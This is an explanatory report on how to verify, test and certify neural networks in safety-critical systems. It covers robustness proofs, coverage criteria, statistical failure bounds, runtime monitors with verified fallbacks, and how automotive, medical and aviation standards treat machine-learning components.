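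Most of this research concerns a narrow set of tasks. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), Tambon, Laberge and colleagues reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and criticised the lack of variety in datasets and types of model. The results in the table above still come from the same few image collections. Only recent work on the method supports activation functions other than ReLU, according to *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

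### The dispute over simple models

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that people can interpret, instead of complex models with explanations added afterwards. She also disputed that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly when the inputs are measurements with a clear meaning. An engineer can follow every path through a small decision tree and find mistakes that a verifier would miss, because a verifier checks only the properties it is given.

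The main objection is that ordinary errors can injure people too. Suppose an unrestricted classifier is right on 95% of images, and any disturbance of up to 2/255 always makes it fail. The SABR network in the table is wrong on 18% of undisturbed images, and a disturbance could affect at most another 18%, the images it classifies correctly but without a proof. If a share p of all images contains such a disturbance, the two error rates are equal when

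$$0.05 + 0.95\,p = 0.18 + 0.18\,p$$

which gives p = 0.17. Even under assumptions that favour the certified network, it makes fewer errors only if more than about one image in six contains a harmful disturbance. An attacker might achieve that, but rain and sensor noise rarely produce the exact pattern that fools a network.

Defenders of restricted models can answer that this calculation counts all errors equally. A braking system may tolerate many unnecessary warnings but not one missed obstacle, and a proof can rule out the dangerous error specifically. This argument is good when the inputs are physical quantities and the proof covers the whole operating domain, but weak for camera images, where the proofs cover only tiny changes to individual pictures.

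For a function with a few physical inputs, the developer should therefore build a simple model first and measure what a larger network adds. For a camera, an assessor who demands a simple or certified network could make the system more dangerous. It is better to restrict the component that acts on the camera network's output, such as the controller, because it usually has few inputs.

### What to change first after a timeout

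Waiting longer is tempting but may achieve little. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos reduced the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100, the best combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy stayed the same. For the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, this cut the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. If a tool has already run for several minutes on a similar network, the assessor should ask for these steps in order:

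1. **Search harder for a counterexample.** If the property is false, no change of verifier or time limit will produce a proof.
2. **Simplify without changing the outputs.** The developer can merge layers that only rescale values, remove unused operations and fix any input that cannot vary in service. This costs no accuracy.
3. **Retrain the same architecture with a small weight on the bounds.** This is the first real change to request, because it needs no new software or hardware in the product, and the developer can increase the weight gradually while watching the accuracy.
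4. **Replace the operation with the loosest bounds.** In an LSTM, this may mean using a time window. In a transformer, it may mean replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation.
5. **Use a smaller network or one that guarantees the property by construction.** This is the largest change, and it is most promising when the network has few inputs.

If the tool cannot start because it does not support an operation, the developer has to begin with step 4. If the tool runs out of memory, the developer may also need a smaller network before retraining can help.

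Before making the first change, the developer should set the lowest acceptable accuracy for each important condition, such as pedestrians at night. Otherwise each round of retraining may lower accuracy a little more, until the network can be verified but misses too many pedestrians. From step 3 onwards, every change produces a new network, so the developer has to repeat the earlier tests and proofs. If accuracy falls below any of these limits, the developer should go back to the previous network and support it with evidence other than a proof.

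## Testing, statistics and runtime monitors where no proof is available

When a verifier times out before deciding whether a property holds, the assessor may still be able to use its partial results. Branch and bound can report both a proved limit on the output and the worst output found so far. Huang and colleagues call this an anytime approximate guarantee if the method can keep narrowing the gap between the two. Suppose a steering command must stay within 10 degrees, and after an hour the proved limit is 11 degrees and the worst command found is 9.2. If the vehicle can tolerate 11 degrees, the developer can relax the requirement to that limit, which is already proved.

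If the gap is too wide, or nobody can write the property down, the developer has to rely on weaker evidence about the network or add a component that keeps the system safe when the network is wrong.

### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Software testers measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that their tests execute. Low coverage is a warning because untested code may contain bugs. A neural network has hardly any branches, because every input goes through the same multiplications and additions. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that a single random input reached 100% code coverage on most of the systems they tested, while activating less than 10% of the neurons.

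They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead. If N is the set of neurons, T the set of tests and t a threshold, neuron coverage is

$$\frac{|\{\,n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}|}{|N|}$$

Neuron coverage is easy to satisfy. In the two-neuron network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the input (0.5, 0) activates both neurons, so one test gives 100% coverage at a threshold of zero. If the output must never exceed 1.9, this test passes with an output of 1, but the input (1, 0) gives 2 and breaks the requirement.

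The choice of activation threshold can greatly change measured neuron coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which the same activations count as 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100% coverage, and notes that unusual behaviour can still appear after that.

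Researchers have since proposed stricter criteria:

| Criterion | What the tests have to achieve |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Each neuron's value falls at least once into each of k equal sections of its range on the training data. |
| Boundary coverage | Each neuron's value goes beyond that range. |
| Top-k coverage | Each neuron is at least once among the k most active in its layer. |
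| Sign-sign coverage | For each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, two inputs switch both neurons on or off while the rest of the earlier layer stays the same. |
| Surprise coverage | The tests include inputs at every level of difference from the training data, judged by the neurons' values. |

Sign-sign coverage adapts a criterion from avionics software, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The adapted criterion applies to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, and an ACAS Xu network has 12,500 such pairs between its six hidden layers.

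### Whether coverage predicts faults

Pei and colleagues combined neuron coverage with a search for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. Across 15 networks, they found on average about one error per second on a laptop. One driving network correctly turned left when shown a picture of a road, but turned right into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. The method is useful because engineers can inspect and fix such failures. But they searched for disagreement as well as coverage, so the results do not show that high coverage finds faults.

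Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether test suites with higher neuron coverage find more faults. They modified two attack algorithms to activate more neurons and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Coverage correlated strongly and positively with the number of faults in only 2 of 64 results, and negatively in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the test images less natural. The study counted successful attacks as faults, so the result may not apply to errors on ordinary images.

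*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven criteria in 210 configurations and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found that coverage was a poor way to decide which tests to run first.

The main opposing claim comes from *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), which introduced a criterion called NLC and reported that it correlates with a test suite's diversity and ability to reveal faults. NLC measures how much neurons' values vary, individually and together, without using a threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with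 the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite includes every test in the smaller one.

Adding a test can lower the NLC score. NLC's developers prevent this by ignoring any test that would do so, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

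An assessor should not accept high neuron coverage as evidence that the tests were sufficient. Coverage of operating conditions is more useful. Suppose engineers describe a driving scene by ten conditions, such as weather and road type, with three possible values each. There are 59,049 complete combinations, but only 405 combinations of two values from different conditions. A developer can test all 405, and test the dangerous ones more. Huang and colleagues describe a method of this kind that sets a minimum number of tests for each combination. It can show whether anyone has tested, say, a partly hidden pedestrian at night, but it doesn't prove anything about the network.

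### What zero failures can show

Suppose a network fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. A single failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

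A common target for the most serious failures in aviation is 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. To support that target by testing alone, a developer would need about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles running day and night would take 34 years, and every update to the network would restart the count. A target of 10<sup>−4</sup> per hour needs 30,000 hours without a failure, which 100 vehicles could complete in under two weeks.

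Simulation is faster. A thousand computers, each simulating a thousand hours of driving per hour, would finish the 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours in 125 days. But the result would be a failure rate in the simulator, and the simulator could easily be wrong about events that happen once in a billion hours.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. An hour of camera images at 10 frames a second would give a bound of 3/36,000, or about 0.008%, per frame if the frames were independent. If that hour contains only 60 different scenes, and frames within a scene nearly always succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from 60 independent tests, which would give a bound of 5% per scene.

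The tests also have to match the conditions in service. If the vehicle spends 1% of its time in snow and no test includes snow, the network could fail every time it snows. The developer should report a separate bound on the failure rate for each important condition. A bound of 1% takes about 300 failure-free tests per condition.

Testing many versions and submitting the one that passes can also give a misleading result. Suppose 20 versions all have a failure rate at the upper bound, so that each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. The assessor should ask how many versions the developer tested, and require fresh tests for the one that goes into the product.

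### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a robustness guarantee for a classifier without analysing its layers. The software adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer cannot change if the input moves by less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

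σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input value, and p is the probability that a noisy copy of the input gets the winning answer, which must be above ½. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) is the point below which a fraction p of the standard normal distribution lies. R is a straight-line distance.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it. If σ is 0.25 and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 0.62. For an image with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, an R of 0.62 allows every value to change by almost 3/255. Using 100,000 copies would raise R only to 0.95.

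The theorem is proven, but the estimate of p has a 0.1% chance of being too high. If a developer certifies 10,000 images, up to about ten of the certificates may be wrong on average. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, not a product that runs the network once on the original image. A camera system that processes 10 frames a second with 1,000 copies per frame would need 10,000 network runs a second. The network must also recognise noisy images well, which usually requires training with noise and somewhat reduces accuracy on clear images.

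### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to put a range around its next output. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead. The developer collects 999 new examples with known distances and sorts the network's errors by size. If the 990th smallest error is 4 metres, the software reports each later estimate plus or minus 4 metres. For another example from the same source, this range has at least a 99% probability of containing the true distance, because the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 errors.

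The 99% is an average over all conditions. If rain makes up 1% of the examples, the range could be wrong every time it rains. The controller can reduce the danger by using the lower end of each range, since underestimating the distance to an obstacle is usually safer than overestimating it.

Verifiers can apply the same idea to a property by drawing random inputs from its input set, as NNV does in its probabilistic mode. Such a check can succeed even when some inputs violate the property. In the two-neuron network, for example, the claim that the output never exceeds 1.99 for inputs between −1 and 1 is false, because (1, 0) gives 2. Yet it holds for 99.75% of inputs drawn uniformly from the square. A method that guarantees only 99% could correctly report success, whereas a proof would have to cover every input. An attacker could choose inputs from the other 0.25% every time, and a faulty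 sensor could keep producing them.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability methods try to explain how a network arrives at its output. One common type highlights the parts of an image that most affected the result. If a pedestrian detector's highlights fall on the zebra crossing rather than the person, the assessor can ask for tests with pedestrians elsewhere on the road. The highlights themselves prove little, since sensible explanations for 100 images do not show what happens on the next one. Huang and colleagues also value explanations after an accident, when investigators need to know why the system behaved as it did.

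Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 papers and concluded that industry has a crucial need for better interpretability. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have since studied transformers in more detail, trying to identify the role of individual parts, such as an attention head that attends from a repeated name back to its first appearance. They usually establish such a role by examining one input at a time.

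In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extend these findings to small regions around an input. They compute bounds on the attention weights that hold for every input in the region, and check whether the head still gives the most attention to the same token. Their method accounts for how queries and keys vary together and for the constraint that the weights add up to 1.

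One study tested a certification method on two attention heads of GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had assigned the same role. When each number representing a token could change by up to 0.0005, the method certified stable attention on 100% of 60 sentences for one head and only 1.7% for the other. At 0.001 the figures were 95% and 0%, and at 0.002 both were 0%. The two heads seem to do the same job on the original sentences, but only one does it reliably when the input changes slightly.

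The table shows how the results vary with model size. The last column is the share of cases in which an attack found no change, so the true rate cannot be higher.

| Model | Parameters | Layer | Largest change | Certified | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transformer | 1,218 | first | 0.02 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| BERT-tiny | about 4 million | second | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
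| GPT-2 small | 124 million | second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

For GPT-2 medium, each example took about 45 minutes. Zhang and colleagues also checked the complete GPT-2 small. They certified that its predicted next token would stay the same in 45 of 50 cases when they compared it with only the 20 most likely tokens, but in just 20 of 50 when they compared it with the full vocabulary. The input changes were only 0.001 to 0.002. By their calibration, that is 3–7% of the change needed to swap a token for its nearest neighbour, so the results do not cover replacing even one word.

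In the method of Zhang and colleagues, the bounds for the first layer follow from calculation alone. For deeper layers, the method estimates part of the error from samples and multiplies the estimate by 1.5 or 2 for safety. The true error could be larger, so it is doubtful that the certificates are sound for these layers, as Zhang and colleagues claim. An assessor should treat the certificates as strong test evidence, not as proofs. An attack found no wrong certificate for 150 inputs at three sizes of change. Even if the attack misses nothing, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 2% on the rate of wrong certificates.

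Stable attention isn't necessarily a good sign. In a 1,218-parameter model with two heads, the head with the more stable attention contributed less to the task, because the task required attention to move with the input. Zhang and colleagues used this to decide which head to remove. Over 20 training runs, the remaining model was right on 84.5% of attacked inputs, compared with 78.5% when they chose the head by the usual gradient measure. They describe this as a minimal demonstration and leave open whether the method works on larger models.

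### A monitor with a simple fallback

Engineers can also design the system so that its safety does not depend on the network. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) recommend such "safety cages" in *Safely Entering the Deep*, after a literature review and workshops with automotive experts in Sweden. In one well-known design, the simplex architecture, a complex controller, in this case the network, normally runs the system, and a simple, verified controller is the fallback. A monitor checks the state of the system at regular intervals and switches to the fallback controller while that controller can still prevent an accident.

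Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at distance d and speed v. The network chooses the acceleration, which can never exceed a. The fallback brakes at a constant rate b, so it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. The monitor runs every T seconds and leaves the network in control only if

$$d \;\ge\; vT + \tfrac12 aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}$$

The first two terms are the furthest the car can travel before the next check, and the last is the braking distance from the highest speed it can reach by then. With v = 20 m/s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the monitor switches to the fallback below about 36 metres.

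The proof uses an inductive invariant, d ≥ v²/(2b), which means the car can still stop in time. If it holds at the start, it holds after every check. When the monitor leaves the network in control, the condition guarantees that the invariant will still hold at the next check, even if the network commands maximum acceleration. When the monitor switches, the car brakes, and the remaining distance shrinks no faster than the braking distance. The proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture or weights, so it holds whatever commands the network gives.

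The weak point is the switching condition, because it depends on correct values for the distance, the speed and the braking rate. If the monitor overestimates the distance by 5 metres, the car starts to brake at 31 metres instead of 36 and hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s. If the road is wet and the car can only brake at 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s even if it starts to brake at 36 metres. If the distance comes from a camera network, the proof still depends on a neural network.

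The developer can allow for these errors by using the lowest expected braking rate and subtracting the largest expected distance error. With the values above, the car would brake fully at 58 metres instead of 36. This makes unnecessary braking more common, and full braking in front of a lorry can cause another accident. The invariant also doesn't hold at the start if a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of the car. The problem is harder still for an aircraft, which cannot stop and wait in the air.

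Some monitors, such as autoencoders, look for unusual inputs instead of checking a physical condition. The safety argument must then account for the unusual inputs they miss. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of unusual inputs. Multiplying these rates gives one uncaught error in 100,000 hours, but only if the monitor is no worse at detecting the inputs that cause the network's errors. If developers trained the network and the monitor on the same recordings, both may fail on the same unfamiliar object. Zhang and Li found no study in their review that focused on defence against such common causes of failure.

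The assessor should ask for tests of the switch, including cases where a sensor freezes, a message arrives late or the network sends no command. The monitor should also use a different sensor from the network wherever possible.

### How much the architecture matters

Most of these methods need only the network's outputs, so they apply to a large transformer as well as to a small ReLU network. The exceptions are coverage criteria and interpretability.

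| Method | What it needs from the network | Effect of the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage and its successors | Internal values | Strong. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, one set of criteria based on neighbouring layers does not carry over to LSTMs or attention. |
| Counting failures | Outputs | Memory and random sampling change what counts as one test. |
| Randomised smoothing | Outputs on noisy inputs | Little, but the input has to be something to which noise can be added, such as pixels. |
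| Conformal prediction | Outputs and correct answers | Memory can make successive errors depend on each other. |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Weights and internal values | Strong, because the methods look for specific parts such as attention heads. |
| Verified fallback | Limits on its commands | None, if the monitor does not use the network's outputs. |

For an LSTM, one independent test is a full run from one reset to the next. Suppose a patient monitor takes a reading every second and resets once a day. After 3,000 hours without a failure, it has processed 10.8 million readings but completed only 125 runs. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound of 2.4% on the probability of failure per day of monitoring, which is far too high for a device that must detect when a patient stops breathing.

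## What safety standards ask about the architecture

Proofs, test results and fallbacks help a developer only if they satisfy the industry's rules. Older safety standards assume that engineers design the software line by line and can read it. Newer rules accept trained models, often with restrictions on how a model may learn and how serious its failures may be, but they rarely restrict its architecture.

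### Where ISO 26262 and neural networks conflict

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, grades risk from ASIL A (lowest) to ASIL D (highest). The grade determines how strongly the standard recommends each development technique. Salay and colleagues reviewed the first edition (2011) and found five areas where a trained model causes difficulty.

| What ISO 26262 assumes | Problem with a trained network | Proposed change |
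|---|---|---|
| Engineers specify each component completely. | Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. | Accept partial specifications, for example that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. |
| Software consists of small parts with separate functions. | A network trained end to end, from camera image to steering command, has no stable parts. | Allow machine learning only inside individual components. |
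| Reviewers can read the code. | The weights mean nothing to a reader. | Define each technique by its purpose, not by its details. |
| Hazards come from malfunctions. | A driver may stop watching the road because the automation usually works. | Include hazards that arise without a malfunction. |
| Known methods find the faults. | Faults can lie in the training data or the network's layout. | Require tools made for such faults. |

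About 40% of the 34 techniques for individual software units do not apply to a network at all. For instance, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no equivalent in a weight matrix. Boundary-value tests carry over unchanged because they need only inputs and outputs. Fault injection does too, because testers can break connections or change weights at random. However, most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over are for the lower ASILs, where the risk is smallest.

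Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, separated the effect of a missing specification from the effect of unreadable software. They gave each highly recommended technique a weight of 2 and each recommended one a weight of 1, then calculated how much of the total weight belongs to techniques that remain usable.

| Situation | Verification techniques | Testing techniques |
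|---|---|---|
| Readable software, no specification | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable software | 26% | 97% |

An ACAS Xu network belongs in the second row because engineers can state its properties in feet and radians. A pedestrian detector has neither a specification nor readable software, so it is harder to verify than the systems in either row.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that unreadable software also hinders formal verification, because engineers need to understand an implementation to interpret the results. This is only partly true of ACAS Xu, because an engineer can judge a counterexample from the aircraft's positions and speeds without knowing what any neuron does. For ordinary code, ISO 26262 recommends, but does not highly recommend, formal verification of software units at ASIL C and D, and makes no recommendation at A and B. A developer who proves a property of a network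 therefore provides evidence that the standard does not require even for handwritten programs.

Salay and colleagues doubt that better training data alone could make the error rate low enough for high ASILs. They want the standard to require fault tolerance, such as two pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets that raise an alarm when they disagree. Architecture matters in that design because the second network should differ from the first, whichever family the first belongs to.

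### Road vehicles, medical devices and the AI Act

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, when a vehicle's sensors or algorithms don't perform well enough. Salay and Czarnecki observed that an early draft dealt with these limitations through driving scenarios and vehicle tests, and added no requirements for developing the software. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, directly addresses AI in road vehicles. The table compares it with three sets of rules from other fields.

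| Document | Models in scope | Choice of architecture | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), road vehicles | AI systems in series-production vehicles, with no list of permitted networks | The developer selects a technology that can meet the safety requirements. | Optional |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), functional safety in general | AI of any kind | It influences which of three classes the system belongs to. | Optional, since a technical report contains no requirements |
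| Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (2024, and a draft from 2025), medical devices | Any model, including one that the manufacturer updates under a plan the agency has authorised | The manufacturer describes it. | Optional |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Any model, including one that keeps learning in use | The provider documents the key design choices and the reasons for them. | Optional |

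The three classes in TR 5469 roughly rank systems by verifiability. Existing functional-safety standards are sufficient for the first class. They are not sufficient for the second, but the developer can identify other methods to cover what the standards lack. For the third, nobody knows a suitable set of methods. An ACAS Xu network would probably fall into the second class, and a language model that writes medical advice into the third. The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to turn this guidance into requirements.

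The AI Act is the only one of the four with the force of law. Its duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A provider who chooses a transformer over a smaller network will have to record why, but the Act does not require providers to choose the network that is easier to verify.

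For aircraft, the Act works through the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In NPA 2025-07, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### Aviation rules and how a model learns

Aviation authorities grade functions by development assurance level (DAL), from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA will at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning (from examples with known correct answers), and only for functions below level B.

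The industry's own draft standard has the same limits. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, the first issue covers only supervised models that do not change in operation, up to DAL C. A second issue is to add techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The target date for the first issue was June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft due by 31 December 2026.

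These limits do not mention LSTMs or transformers, so an assessor has to work out what they imply for each family:

- **Feedforward networks, LSTMs and transformers** are within the draft's scope if developers train them on labelled examples. An LSTM's state changes during operation, but its weights stay fixed, so it does not count as a model that keeps learning. A transformer that first learned from unlabelled text is a doubtful case.
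- **Autoencoders** normally learn from unlabelled data, which puts them outside the first issue. An autoencoder that monitors a permitted network could therefore be harder to approve than the network itself.
- **Deep Boltzmann machines** also learn without labels. If a developer later adjusts the weights with labelled examples, as in the gearbox classifier, the authority would have to decide which stage counts.
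- **GANs** matter here mainly as development tools. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that an AI-based tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. On that principle, a GAN that produces test images nobody checks would need qualification.

EASA's own proposal has a broader scope than the draft standard. It covers both supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Autoencoders would be in scope if the proposal takes effect in this form. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal would apply the framework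 to individual areas of aviation.

EASA's concept papers serve as guidance until rules exist. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning, and EASA states that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". In June, EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. Comments are due by 12 August.

The limit at level C makes statistical evidence far more practical. Failures at that level should typically occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. Under the 3/n rule, showing this takes 300,000 hours without a failure, compared with 3 billion at level A. A hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day would reach that total in 300 days. SAE International and EUROCAE also say their approach is based on performance thresholds and accepted errors, which suits test evidence better than proofs.

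A developer can't claim a lower level for a network just because it is one part of a larger system. The argument for a fallback must therefore be based on what the fallback does when the network fails.

### Two requirements that depend on the architecture

EASA requires developers to explain a model's outputs to the people who check the model and those who use it. Bezzecchi and colleagues list a more interpretable architecture as one way to do this, along with methods such as heat maps. Where nobody can fully explain the model, EASA expects additional safety measures to compensate, so a developer may still choose an opaque network.

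EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a numerical limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. Developers can obtain this bound from theory or from tests, and the size of the network affects the two kinds of bound very differently.

A basic theoretical bound treats training as a choice among N possible networks. With 95% confidence, the chosen network's true error rate differs from its error rate on n independent training examples by at most

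$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln 40}{2n}}$$

If each of an ACAS Xu network's 13,305 parameters takes up 32 bits, there are 2<sup>425,760</sup> possible networks, and the developer needs about 1.5 billion examples to keep the difference below one percentage point. For GPT-2 small, the developer needs about 14 trillion examples.

If the developer instead measures the error on examples that played no part in development, there is only one network to consider, so N is 1 and about 18,400 examples are enough for either model. More refined theoretical bounds can be tighter than this one, but an authority that insisted on theory rather than accepting separate test data would still put large networks at a disadvantage. Both calculations assume that the examples match the conditions in service.

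Authorities do not yet require formal proofs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal methods as "being explored as acceptable means of compliance", and a EUROCAE (2025) video shows that the committee behind the draft standard has discussed their use. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that EASA's objectives come without regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. A developer who wants credit for a proof should therefore agree on the method with the authority before starting.

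In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is learning from individual applications before it writes general rules. Collins Aerospace applied with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, a DAL D function. It submitted a description of the architecture and operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance. The FAA also limits its initial approvals to models that no longer learn in operation.

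### The EASA and Collins trial of formal methods

EASA and Collins tested formal methods on a more demanding example in a joint project called ForMuLA, which ended in April 2023. The example was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use by maintenance staff on the ground. According to EASA's summary, the project combined formal methods with statistics to assess data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

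The project concluded that formal methods can help meet several key objectives in EASA's concept paper. It also found that the tools need further development before they can handle large models with many inputs. EASA and Collins deliberately recommended no particular tool.

EASA lists the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained model among the project's subjects. For a trained model, stability amounts to local robustness, which a verifier can prove for one fixed network. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes to the training data do not change the resulting model much. Because this property concerns every network the algorithm might have produced, a proof about one network cannot establish it. The developer can retrain several times on slightly different data and compare the results.

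The positive conclusion comes partly from Collins Aerospace, which has an interest in it. The company's 2023 slides list "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among the project's goals. In the 2025 competition, most tools solved every problem on the networks that Collins contributed. This result supports the conclusion for networks of this size, but not for large camera networks or language models.

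EASA planned to use the findings in one task of MLEAP, a research project it launched in May 2022. EASA lists MLEAP's test cases as speech recognition for air traffic control, drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, and visual inspection for maintenance. Of the three, only ACAS Xu has inputs in physical units, so it is the only one for which a proof can easily cover a large part of the operating domain.

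### An assessment record for one component

None of these rules prescribes a common form for recording what an assessor has learned about a network. The example below uses seven entries. The component and the results are invented, and the component's network is similar in size to the smallest that Collins contributed.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs. 60,000 parameters, 400 inputs, one output, no internal state, no sampling. The verifier and the product use the same file with 32-bit weights. |
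| Role | The network estimates how many hours a bearing has left. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground to schedule its replacement. |
| Property | For each of 200 recorded windows of sensor readings, errors of up to 10% in the last four vibration readings raise the estimate by at most 20 hours. |
| Method | A sound verifier with branch and bound ran for up to 100 seconds per window. A second tool with a different method repeated the proofs, and the developer ran every counterexample on the product's hardware. |
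| Result | 191 proofs, 6 counterexamples and 3 timeouts. For the last 9 windows, the verifier proved a weaker limit of 60 hours. |
| Not shown | Behaviour on other windows, larger errors, a slow drift in all readings, the code that scales the readings, and whether the original estimates are correct. |
| Compensating measures | Staff subtract 100 hours from every estimate. They replace every bearing after 5,000 hours at the latest, as they did before the network existed, and keep the existing inspections. |

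The property limits only increases in the estimate, because overly long estimates are the dangerous ones. The six counterexamples show that the network does not meet the 20-hour requirement, but the proved limit of 60 hours is still usable. Of the 100 hours that staff subtract from the estimate, 60 cover errors in the four readings and 40 cover the network's ordinary mistakes.

To justify those 40 hours, the developer needs test data. Suppose 300 bearings ran until they failed, and no estimate exceeded the actual remaining life by more than 40 hours. By the 3/n rule, the developer could then be 95% confident that such an overestimate would occur for at most 1% of similar bearings. That bound is too weak for the estimate to be the only protection against a bearing failure in flight.

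The fixed limit provides the stronger protection. If a bearing has run for t hours and the network estimates f(x) more, staff replace it when its total running time reaches

$$\min\big(5000,\; t + f(x) - 100\big)$$

At 4,000 hours, an estimate of 700 remaining hours leads to replacement at 4,600. An estimate of 2,000 leads to replacement at 5,000, the same as without the network. The network can only bring the replacement forward. This is true for any architecture, but the arrangement works only if staff keep doing the inspections. If they skip inspections because they trust the network, they create a hazard without any malfunction, a kind that Salay and colleagues found missing from ISO 26262.

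The entry on what was not shown includes the scaling code because the draft aviation standard treats a model and the data processing it needs as a single unit. A proof about the network file alone therefore covers only part of what the authority will assess. The developer can close this gap by adding the scaling to the verified network.

If the airline later wanted to keep bearings in service beyond 5,000 hours, the fixed limit would no longer protect against an estimate that is too long. The network would then need much stronger evidence, even though its architecture and weights had not changed.
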